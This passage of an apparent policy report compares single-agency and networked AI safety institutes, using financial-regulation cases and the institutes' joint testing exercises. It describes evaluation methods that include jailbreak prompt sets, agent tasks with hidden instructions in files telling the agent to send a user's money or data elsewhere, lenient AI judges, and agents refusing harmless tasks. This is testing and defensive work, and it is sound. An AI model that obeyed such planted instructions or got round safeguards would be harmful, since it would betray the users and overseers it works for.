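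The Committee released the Basel II accord in June 2004, but the American agencies had not settled how to apply it. An impact study later showed that the minimum capital required of American banks would fall sharply. In September 2005, the agencies postponed their timetable again. Two months later, Tarullo (2005), a law professor, told the Senate that the process was years past its original target date. The agencies finished the rule for the largest banks at the end of 2007, and the simpler version for other banks was still a proposal in September 2008, according to GAO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2008).

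GAO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2007), an earlier report by Congress's audit office, attributes part of the delay to the agencies' different perspectives, which largely followed from the institutions each one supervised. The FDIC worried that capital would fall too far and that small banks would face stricter requirements than large ones for similar risks. The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervised most of the banks that would use the new models, stressed the weaknesses of the old rules. The thrift regulator was concerned about mortgages.

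The delay also affected other countries. The EU and many others were starting a year before the United States, an interval supervisors called the gap year. Some foreign supervisors would not let American banks use the advanced models in their countries until the banks could use them at home. American examiners had to assess foreign banks' American subsidiaries for foreign regulators without a final American rule to apply. Differences between national rules, such as when a loan counts as in default, also made it hard for banks to use the same models in several countries.

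#### Did the division weaken the American position?

In November 2003, members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the regulators that their disagreements had weakened the American negotiating position and produced a worse deal for American institutions. Regulatory officials told GAO that the agencies' different expertise had produced a better outcome than a single representative could have achieved. Both sides had an interest in their answer. The officials, for example, were defending an arrangement that included all their agencies in the negotiations.

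Prabhakar (2013), in *Varieties of Regulation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that in a country with several regulators, an agency that is losing arguments at home can seek an agreement abroad to strengthen its position. On this account, the Federal Reserve pursued the Basel standards more because of its turf wars with other American regulators than because it wanted a "level playing field" for banks. Once foreign regulators had agreed to an accord, the Fed's domestic rivals had to adopt it or be seen to reject it.

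On this account, dividing authority among several regulators can produce more international agreements, but these will usually be non-binding because no single agency can promise to change the law. Coordinated states, where regulators and industry work together, can be expected to prefer binding agreements. If so, members of a networked AI institute may be unusually keen to sign agreements with foreign partners, and those partners should check whether the rest of the government agrees.

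#### Structure or interest?

Having several agencies clearly slowed the American rule, because each of them could hold it up. But even a single regulator would have had good reason to pause after a study showed that capital might drop sharply. The banks also objected. Herring (2007) said in a presentation that the plan had assumed neither the largest banks nor the others would object.

The number of agencies doesn't explain the European case either. The EU had dozens of national supervisors and started on time. One reason was that it could pass a directive by majority vote and oblige every member to apply it, whereas the American agencies had to reach agreement among themselves. Another was that the rules let members keep some of their differences. Herring counted up to 168 ways for a European bank to implement them.

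The delay may also have done some good. Tarullo (2008), in *Banking on Basel*, questioned whether such extensive harmonisation of bank rules was useful. The agencies had kept an older limit on total borrowing, the leverage ratio, alongside the new risk-based rules, and the FDIC valued it as a safeguard.

In contrast, the SEC could act alone on investment banks. In 2004 it created a voluntary scheme under which the banks calculated their capital in line with the Basel standards. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers joined before they collapsed. Economists still dispute how much the scheme contributed to their collapse, but it shows that a regulator able to decide quickly does not necessarily decide well.

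American regulators split along similar lines over the next accord, Basel III. American Banker's *Regulators Struggle for Way Forward on Basel III Leverage Ratio* reported that the FDIC wanted a stricter leverage ratio than the Federal Reserve and the OCC would accept. The agencies' interests seem fairly stable, so changing their leaders probably wouldn't remove the disagreement.

### American insurance and the international supervisors

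American states have regulated insurance since the nineteenth century, so the United States had no national regulator to send to meetings of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. State regulators attended instead, usually working through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.

Britain had a single regulator for banking, securities and insurance, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which wanted stronger international insurance rules. Prabhakar found that the FSA and its European partners failed because the association made decisions by consensus, which allowed the "fragmented and under-resourced" American state regulators to protect the existing arrangements by refusing to agree to changes. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the one-voice argument.

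The American states were both influential and uncooperative. Their structure mattered less than their interest in keeping control of insurance and the rule that let them do it. The AI Network also seems to work by something close to consensus, so a divided member could presumably block an agreement as easily as a unified one.

Congress created the Federal Insurance Office inside the Treasury in 2010, after the financial crisis. The office could represent the United States among the international supervisors, and the Federal Reserve also took a seat because it had gained authority over some insurance groups. But the states went on regulating insurers, so a foreign supervisor still had to ask whether they would go along with what the federal office said.

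The new law was more effective where it let the federal government override the states. In 2017 the United States signed an agreement with the EU on reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. American states had required foreign reinsurers to set aside money in the United States as security for their debts. The agreement gave the states five years to lift this requirement for European reinsurers that met certain conditions, and the states changed their rules. If a state did not comply, federal law allowed the insurance office to declare that the agreement overrode the state's rules. Unlike a hub that only speaks for its members, a hub with this power can keep a promise even when its members would prefer not to.

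### American audit inspectors and China

A dispute between the United States and China helps to separate the effect of regulatory structure from that of national interest, because the outcome changed while the number of Chinese bodies involved did not. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which must regularly inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. China refused to admit the inspectors, citing its sovereignty and state secrets laws.

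An agreement with China required both the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which supervises listed companies, and the Ministry of Finance, which oversees accounting firms. In May 2013, they signed a memorandum with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) that allowed it to request audit papers for enforcement cases but did not provide for inspections. The PCAOB later complained that it still could not get relevant documents in time.

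In December 2020, Congress passed a law banning trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. A year later, the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could have lost their American listings.

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed a new protocol with the same two Chinese bodies. Its inspectors spent that autumn in Hong Kong examining the work of KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and the PCAOB withdrew its determination in December. In May 2023, it reported significant deficiencies in seven of the eight audits its inspectors had reviewed.

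The need for two signatures may have slowed the talks and made it easier for each body to blame the other, but it can't explain why China refused for so long or why it then agreed. The threat of losing access to American investors is a much better explanation, and it is the kind of pressure Bach and Newman mean when they include penalties in regulatory capacity.

AI safety institutes have nothing comparable to threaten each other with. Partners of a network-form institute like CnAISDA should therefore be careful about blaming its structure if it does not share information about a model. The government may not want to share, and combining the members into a single agency would not change that.

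### Wirecard and the two German bodies

In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. The *Financial Times* had been publishing allegations of false accounting for years.

Germany split the checking of listed companies' accounts between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation, carried out the examinations but relied on companies to cooperate. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could step in with legal powers if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had serious doubts about FREP's work. In February 2019, BaFin asked FREP to examine some of Wirecard's accounts. FREP was still examining them when the company collapsed more than a year later.

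The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which brings together the EU's national market regulators, reviewed the case and reported in November 2020 that BaFin and FREP understood each other's roles differently, particularly in cases of possible fraud. Strict confidentiality rules may also have kept them from sharing relevant information with each other and with other authorities. Both problems came directly from splitting the work between two bodies.

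But ESMA also criticised how FREP had examined the accounts and saw a risk that the finance ministry could influence BaFin. Wirecard was one of the thirty companies in Germany's leading share index and a rare German success in financial technology. BaFin responded to the newspaper's reports in early 2019 by banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against journalists. BaFin made these decisions itself and could have made them just as easily without FREP.

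Germany nevertheless ended its two-body system with a 2021 law that made BaFin solely responsible from January 2022. Frauds of this size are rare, so it is too early to know whether one body will catch the next one sooner.

The Wirecard case mostly involved poor communication within Germany, so it bears on international cooperation only indirectly. A country can't pass on a warning abroad if the body that talks to foreign partners never receives it. Germany's planned AI safety institute will face a similar problem if the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency each test models under their own confidentiality rules. The two agencies could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance what they may tell each other and which of them acts on a suspicion.

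### One regulator in Britain, two in American markets

Britain's FSA shows that a single regulator can fail too. By 2001 it had taken over the work of several older bodies, and it did not have to negotiate with other supervisors before approving a bank's risk models. In June 2007, it allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. By September, customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. Britain abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided most of its work between two new regulators, one for the financial strength of banks and insurers and one for the conduct of firms and markets.

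Having one regulator did not always help Britain abroad either. Prabhakar's thesis also covers the EU's 2010 negotiations on hedge funds, in which France won strict, binding rules over British opposition, even though London had the EU's largest hedge fund industry and France had hardly any. Prabhakar credits collaboration between French regulators and industry, and the EU's majority voting, which let France build a coalition and overrule Britain.

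The United States cooperates well on securities despite having two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. Both signed IOSCO's stricter memorandum before many countries with a single securities regulator did, and American authorities have used the original memorandum about as much as the single regulators of France and Britain have.

The SEC can usually answer a foreign request without consulting the bank regulators or the CFTC, but no American bank regulator could finish the Basel II rule without the others. Lavelle's *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Governance of Finance* argues that the fragmented American system keeps the country from acting as a unit in international forums, but a fraud investigation rarely requires that. The number of regulators that must agree to a task therefore predicts cooperation better than the number a country has. This fits the prediction that networked AI safety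 institutes will struggle mainly with work that needs every member's consent.

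## Do single-agency institutes do more in joint evaluations?

Most of the institutes' joint testing so far has used publicly available models, and networks should do about as well as single agencies at that kind of work.

Single-agency institutes have done more in joint evaluations. They have led all three of the Network's joint exercises, once together with Japan's mixed institute, and have run most of the tests. But the gap is much smaller without Britain and Singapore, and Australia ran models in two exercises before it had an institute.

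### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and met weekly to compare notes. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes wanted to practice testing together and knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for the model.

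On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the Americans measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then shared their code, read through the model's answers together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs picked out the final answer and how long an answer they allowed. After the teams corrected for this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The British figure was 94.8%.

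The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The teams chose to prompt the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions and scored it at 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. A basic prompt gives some idea of what a casual user would get, while a carefully improved one comes closer to showing what the model can do, which matters more when the ability is dangerous. Two governments that exchanged only their scores could easily mistake a difference in prompting effort for a disagreement about the model.

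The American institute also ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

The next exercise, published in February 2025, therefore focused on languages. Singapore and Japan led the main part, and Britain led a smaller part on cybersecurity. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English, French and Mandarin to Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

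The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts, although they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on a software toolkit called Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Native speakers at each institute then marked the answers in one to three languages.

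Another AI model, the "judge", marked the same answers. Institutes would like to rely on such judges because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses. The human markers rated 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly within 10 to 15% of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

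The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. In four of the ten languages the figure was 5% or less. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of text for training AI models, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

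Canada's markers also noticed that one copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so under Canadian law the prompt did not test what its designers intended. Testers in another country could easily have missed this, so it is a good example of what a joint exercise can add to the work of a single well-funded institute.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal French benchmark, which alone produced about 130,000 test samples. Japan and South Korea translated material, and the United States and Singapore contributed to the analysis. The members had agreed on their prompts beforehand, which made the review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across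 Global Languages* (2025). A networked institute supplied specialist material, and a single agency ran the tests. This fits the prediction that networks bring existing expertise to joint tests, though it is only one case.

### Agents

All ten members except the United States took part in the July 2025 exercise, which covered AI agents, models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) calls it the largest the members had run. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

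#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to someone else. A third group contained traps, such as a password in one of a batch of tweets the agent had to post. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

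Human markers passed an average of 46% of one model's attempts and 23% of the other's. These rates are far below those in the multilingual exercise, but the models and tasks were different, and an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it. Low ability could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team, which analysed the Farsi results, found that agents often started harmful tasks but could not finish them because they failed to use the tools properly. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

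Two AI judges marked the attempts, and they did worse than the judge in the multilingual exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The developer of the less accurate judge claimed support only for English. The human markers passed roughly 35% of attempts overall, so a judge that failed every attempt would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, less often than the second judge did in its worst language.

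The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were usually more lenient than the human graders, though not in Mandarin. A government that relied on them would therefore tend to overestimate how safe agents were, particularly in languages that few of its staff could check.

France and South Korea added their own experiments. The original instructions asked the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so France wrote simpler instructions and tried them on a model it hosted itself. South Korea varied the randomness of a model's answers, which made no significant difference, and tested models of different sizes. Larger models generally behaved more safely, with one exception the team could not explain.

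#### Cybersecurity

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. They changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes.

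The testers also found faults in the tests. The records showed signs of technical problems, such as files that would not download, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A low score for hacking ability may therefore be falsely reassuring because the test itself was faulty. This is a safety problem for any institute, and finding it requires people to read the transcripts. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with that analysis.

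The testers used an implementation of Cybench that US CAISI had written, even though the United States did not take part in the exercise. The institute's change of mission that June may explain its absence. If so, one minister's decision was enough to take the country out.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them?

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. They mainly wanted to know whether African researchers have real control over the AI tests they contribute to. They compiled 29 records, one for each member in each exercise, with nine members in the last exercise. Seven records are empty because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so 22 describe a role.

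Designing a test and running the models were separate roles in the joint evaluations. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other members, Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the agent exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

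Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, adding coverage of risks that matter in Kenya. Singapore then ran them on its own system and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya as having a permanent evaluation team but found no public sign that it had dedicated computing power. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) emphasised the office's role as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

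The coding is approximate because reports may omit some roles and probably describe the leaders' work most fully. Sources also disagree about who led the agent exercise. Seah and colleagues name Singapore and Britain, while the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* adds Japan. If the Australian account is right, Japan is an exception to the rule that leaders run the models, since it has no recorded model runs in that exercise.

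Adan and colleagues also observe that the judges in the agent exercise did worst in the languages of countries with little control over the tests, though they do not claim a causal link. The multilingual exercise did not fit this pattern, since its judge did worst in Japanese and Japan was one of the leaders.

### Comparing roles with form

Adan and colleagues did not record whether each institute was a single agency or a network, so the table combines their totals with the earlier classification of the institutes. "Designed" means the institute led the exercise or contributed new tasks, tools or measures. "Took part" counts only exercises in which the institute had a recorded role.

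| Member | Form at the time | Took part | Led | Designed | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Single agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Singapore | Closer to single agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | Single agency, with partners | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | Single agency | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Single agency, also a regulator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Japan | Mixed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
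| France | Network | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | Network, with its own budget | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | No institute | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Kenya | No institute | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The five single agencies ran models in nine of their 12 recorded appearances, and the two networks did so in one of four. Britain and Singapore account for six of the nine. Without those two countries and the pilot, whose report names only its leaders, the single agencies ran models in two of five appearances. If France or Canada had run models in one more of the networks' four appearances, the networks would have had the higher rate.

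The absence of networks among the leaders is also weak evidence. Four of the ten members have led at least one exercise, and a random choice of four would have a one in three chance of including neither France nor Canada (70 of the 210 possible groups).

Outside the leading group, the order is reversed for design, with networks contributing new material in two of four appearances (both French) and single agencies in one of five. These numbers are too small to show that networks are better at design, but they are evidence against the idea that a networked institute can only follow instructions.

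Australia's record is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a central agency is necessary. Australia had no institute, so its industry department relied on researchers from five organisations. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists them as Data61 (part of the national science agency CSIRO), the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and an AI institute at the University of New South Wales. This was effectively a network. Australia ran models in both exercises and had about 14 credited authors in the agent exercise, more than Singapore or Britain. If we count it as a network, the networks' share of model runs rises from one in four to three in six.

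#### Other explanations

An institute's age seems to explain its role in joint evaluations better than its structure does. INESIA was ten days old when the multilingual results appeared, and France ran no models in that exercise. By July it was running its own tests. South Korea's institute and the EU AI Office, both single agencies, also went from running no models to running their own tests between the two exercises. Britain, the United States and Singapore had institutes before the Network existed, so it isn't surprising that they led its first test.

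The leaders also ran the tests on their own software, Singapore on Moonshot and Britain on Inspect. The institute that knows the software best is the obvious one to run the tests, and it may then keep doing so out of habit. A single agency may find it easier to build such software, but an institute of any structure could build it with more money or an earlier start.

Money alone explains less than one might expect. The American institute helped lead the pilot on a budget only somewhat larger than the Canadian institute's, which ran nothing. Canada's central budget also did not put it ahead of France.

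Canada may have chosen its role. It translated prompts, marked answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. This work needs scarce skills, while running an openly available model does not. Adan and colleagues stress that documents cannot show whether an institute chose not to run models or was unable to. They plan to interview participants, which would help settle the question.

### British and American tests of unreleased models

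Britain and the United States have gone further than the Network by testing models together before release. This work began with a memorandum of April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* commits the two institutes to a joint test of a public model, which they carried out as a pilot that autumn, and to working towards shared methods, infrastructure and processes for evaluation.

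The cooperation began with an exchange of results. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested a near-final version and passed its results to the American one. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reproduces the announcement and speculates that the British institute had only shallow access to the model, because Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. A tester with shallow access might miss abilities that users later discover with more time and better techniques.

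That autumn, both institutes tested an upgraded version of the same model before its release on 22 October 2024. They looked at biology, cyberattacks, software development and how well the model's safeguards worked. Anthropic confirmed the testing in an addendum to its documentation for the model, along with a separate assessment by METR, an independent evaluation group. The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the public could use the model. In December they followed with a report on OpenAI's o1, in which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. (US AISI was the American institute's name at the time.)

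These tests were somewhere between a joint evaluation and a very close exchange of information. The institutes examined the same model in the same period and published one report, but each kept control of its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". The o1 report similarly has separate sections for the British methods and results on software and AI development. Keeping the tests separate may be the most practical arrangement when a developer allows only a short time before release, since two teams that had to agree on every setting, as in the pilot, would spend much of that time debugging.

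Both institutes were single agencies, as one would expect if networks struggle to arrange such tests. But they were also in the two best-placed countries, since Anthropic and OpenAI are American and Britain had already tested one of Anthropic's models. Other single agencies, such as South Korea's, Singapore's and the EU AI Office, do not appear to have published joint tests of unreleased models either, which suggests that having one head and one budget is not enough. The main constraint is probably whether developers are willing to take part.

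### Joint testing since July 2025

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by the Network as of October 2026. The members have turned to agreeing on methods instead. US CAISI hosted their San Diego meeting in December 2025 (US CAISI, 2026). This brought the American institute back to the Network's technical work after it missed the agent exercise, but did not require it to test anything with the other members.

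Networked institutes have been at least as active as single-agency ones in this work on methods. UK AISI lists three papers that members published around the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The French and Canadian institutes wrote one each, and Singapore wrote the third. INESIA's paper advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. A single team can write a paper like this, so a network's structure should matter least for this kind of task.

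Pairs of countries have continued joint testing. In January 2026, the South Korean and Singaporean institutes finished testing whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary office work, as described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). They used 12 tasks, such as onboarding a new employee or navigating websites, and covered five kinds of risk, including failing to recognise a password as sensitive and sharing internal information with outsiders.

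The test addressed two weaknesses of the 2025 agent exercise. According to the full report, published in June (Singapore AISI, 2026), the institutes wanted tasks, tools and environments closer to real use, and they agreed on the agent's main features before starting. Two institutes can settle such details more easily than nine.

Neither this pair nor the British and American one includes a networked institute. The memorandum that the South Korean and Canadian institutes signed in July 2026 could lead to the first published test by a pair that includes one.

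## What do institutes tell each other, and does structure affect it?

An institute that takes no part in a test can still learn from the institutes that ran it. So far, though, institutes have also published most of what they have told each other, and a network should be able to publish as easily as a single agency. Structure could matter more for unpublished results, but developers and security services control most of those.

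### Sorting information by sensitivity

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by sharing information with the whole Network. Sharing could bring countries' safety standards closer together, which would spare developers conflicting requirements and give them less reason to move to the most lenient country. It could also build trust and let more institutes work on the same problems. The main danger is a leak. A developer whose secrets got out might stop cooperating, and a rival state or a criminal could use the information.

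Thurnherr proposes that institutes ask whether each piece of information includes anything that belongs to a company, and whether a leak could make AI more capable or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they should share it with the Network by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

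Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute are safe to share by default. Preliminary research, forecasts of what future models will do and detailed testing methods need a case-by-case decision. For example, criminals can also use a technique that draws out a model's dangerous abilities in a test. Thurnherr would withhold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access to unreleased models and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

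Thurnherr would also keep an unreleased model's score from the Network, because it could reveal information about an upcoming product to the developer's competitors. After the release, the institutes could consider sharing the score, though too much detail might still damage their relations with the developer.

This proposal rests on reasoning, and nobody has tested it on real exchanges. It is based on British and American interests, so a country without a frontier AI company might well draw the lines elsewhere. It also leaves out how the receiving institute is organised, which affects the risk of a leak. Suppose Britain sends a file to the nine other members, and each body that holds a copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure). The chance of a leak is then about 9%. If two of the nine are networks in which four bodies each hold a copy, there are 15 holders (7 +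 8) and the chance rises to about 14%. A network could avoid this extra risk by keeping the file at one body, but then its other bodies could not help to interpret it.

### What the institutes have shared

The record up to late 2026 fits the proposal fairly well, apart from some results that Britain published earlier than it would suggest.

| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Record |
|---|---|---|
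| Testing software | Share by default | Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are public |
| Testing standards | Share by default | Members published a joint guide in July 2026 |
| Detailed testing methods | Case by case | Members exchanged code and prompts in joint tests of public models |
| Results after a model's release | Case by case | Britain and the United States published several |
| Results before release | Keep from the Network, perhaps tell an ally | Britain gave the United States its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
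| Company secrets | Keep from the Network, perhaps tell an ally | No known exchange |

#### Inspect and the guide

Inspect is open-source software that UK AISI wrote for running evaluations. It sends questions to a model, handles errors and records the answers, and it includes many public benchmarks. Anyone can download it, and there seems to be no public list of its users. Known users include the British testers in the Network's joint exercises and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of China's CnAISDA. A laboratory inside a network can adopt Inspect without the other members' consent, so structure should make little difference to whether an institute uses it.

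Common software would have prevented some of the confusion over scores in the 2024 pilot. But if every institute runs the same faulty task with it, they will all get the same wrong result and take the agreement as confirmation. Thurnherr calls this danger a research "monoculture" and leaves it outside the framework.

The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026 recommends Inspect and Moonshot to outside evaluators. Much of its advice is about avoiding misleading scores. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report the score from another, because a prompt tuned on the final questions will make the model look better than it is. Out of 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore, 75 to tune the prompts and 22 for the reported score. They should also keep complete logs, with the exact model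 version and settings, and check AI judges against human markers. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it and still disagree about whether a score is alarming.

The guide relies heavily on draft guidance from NIST and refers readers to a joint paper by the British and American institutes for log analysis. US CAISI had noted in February that the members' early consensus reflected many of its own efforts. The institutes with the most testing experience therefore supplied much of the common method. Smaller members, including Australia's institute, also contributed, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Australia was still setting up its institute two months earlier.

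#### What evaluators should disclose

In February the members had left open how much an evaluator should disclose. The Canadian institute proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED). The institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default, explain a test's purpose and method, identify the exact model and settings, and report how uncertain the result is. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar questions. If another model scored 87, a foreign partner with only the two scores couldn't tell which model is better.

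Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest. This could be awkward for the institutes themselves, because most depend on the goodwill of the developers whose models they test.

The Canadian institute would withhold datasets about weapons or cyberattacks, instructions for getting around safeguards, and enough test questions to stop developers training a model on the whole test. It distinguishes what the public may see from what governments and developers may see. For instance, evaluators could securely send members of the Network results that document jailbreak methods. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share such methods. The difference may arise because Thurnherr wrote for the two institutes that would send most of the information, while the Canadian institute would probably receive more than it sent.

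ISED's page places the paper in a series with posts from France's INESIA, Singapore's institute and the safety unit of the EU AI Office. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the complete applications people use as well as the models inside them. Two networks and two institutes at the single-agency end each contributed one post, which fits the prediction that both forms share published methods about equally readily.

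#### The Mythos results

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI published its test results six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), although by Thurnherr's reasoning results for such a model should not go even to the Network. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

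Anthropic had already announced the dangerous ability, which presumably made publication easier. The institute could also describe how well the model did in simulations without helping attackers, but details of the real weaknesses that Mythos had found in software could have helped them. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access because European banks and governments relied on some of that software, but for weeks no European institution could see the findings, The Next Web reported.

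Publishing the scores gave other governments a reason to contact Britain. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Governments can also stop publishing, as happened later with US CAISI's public reports.

Britain's speed is weak evidence for the single-agency structure. The Star describes UK AISI as the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, so neither the networked institutes nor the single agencies in South Korea and Singapore had a result to publish or withhold.

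#### Agreements between pairs of countries

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 agreement. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, along with work on common standards. The two governments agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The UK and Canada first agreed on staff exchanges in 2024. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) lists "a new secondments initiative", shared priority access to British computing power and a joint research programme. The plan for secondments (temporary postings to another organisation) seems to have produced little in more than two years, although some may have taken place without an announcement. Canada's structure could be part of the reason, since a ministry can't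 easily lend out researchers who work for somebody else. But the Canadian institute did not yet exist when the two governments made this first agreement, and both countries have since changed prime minister.

Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia includes staff exchanges, according to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026), which is a firmer commitment than the one with Canada. This would fit the idea that networks make vaguer promises, but Australia had no finished institute of either form. The agreements are otherwise very similar. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists emerging capabilities, risks and best practices for testing. Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) reports that the South Korean and Canadian institutes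 agreed to exchange information on risks, methodologies and tools, and the Australian Government describes its own agreement with Canada in almost the same words.

The British-Canadian agreement unusually provides that sensitive reporting will go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Cabinet Office does not define sensitive reporting, which might mean intelligence about attackers more than test results. Canada, whose institute is networked, has access to these channels, while South Korea and Singapore, whose institutes are single agencies, do not. For the most secret material, a long-standing alliance seems to matter more than the institute's structure.

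### One result in two institutes

Suppose an institute discovers that a model can break into software that hospitals use, and a foreign institute asks for the unpublished result.

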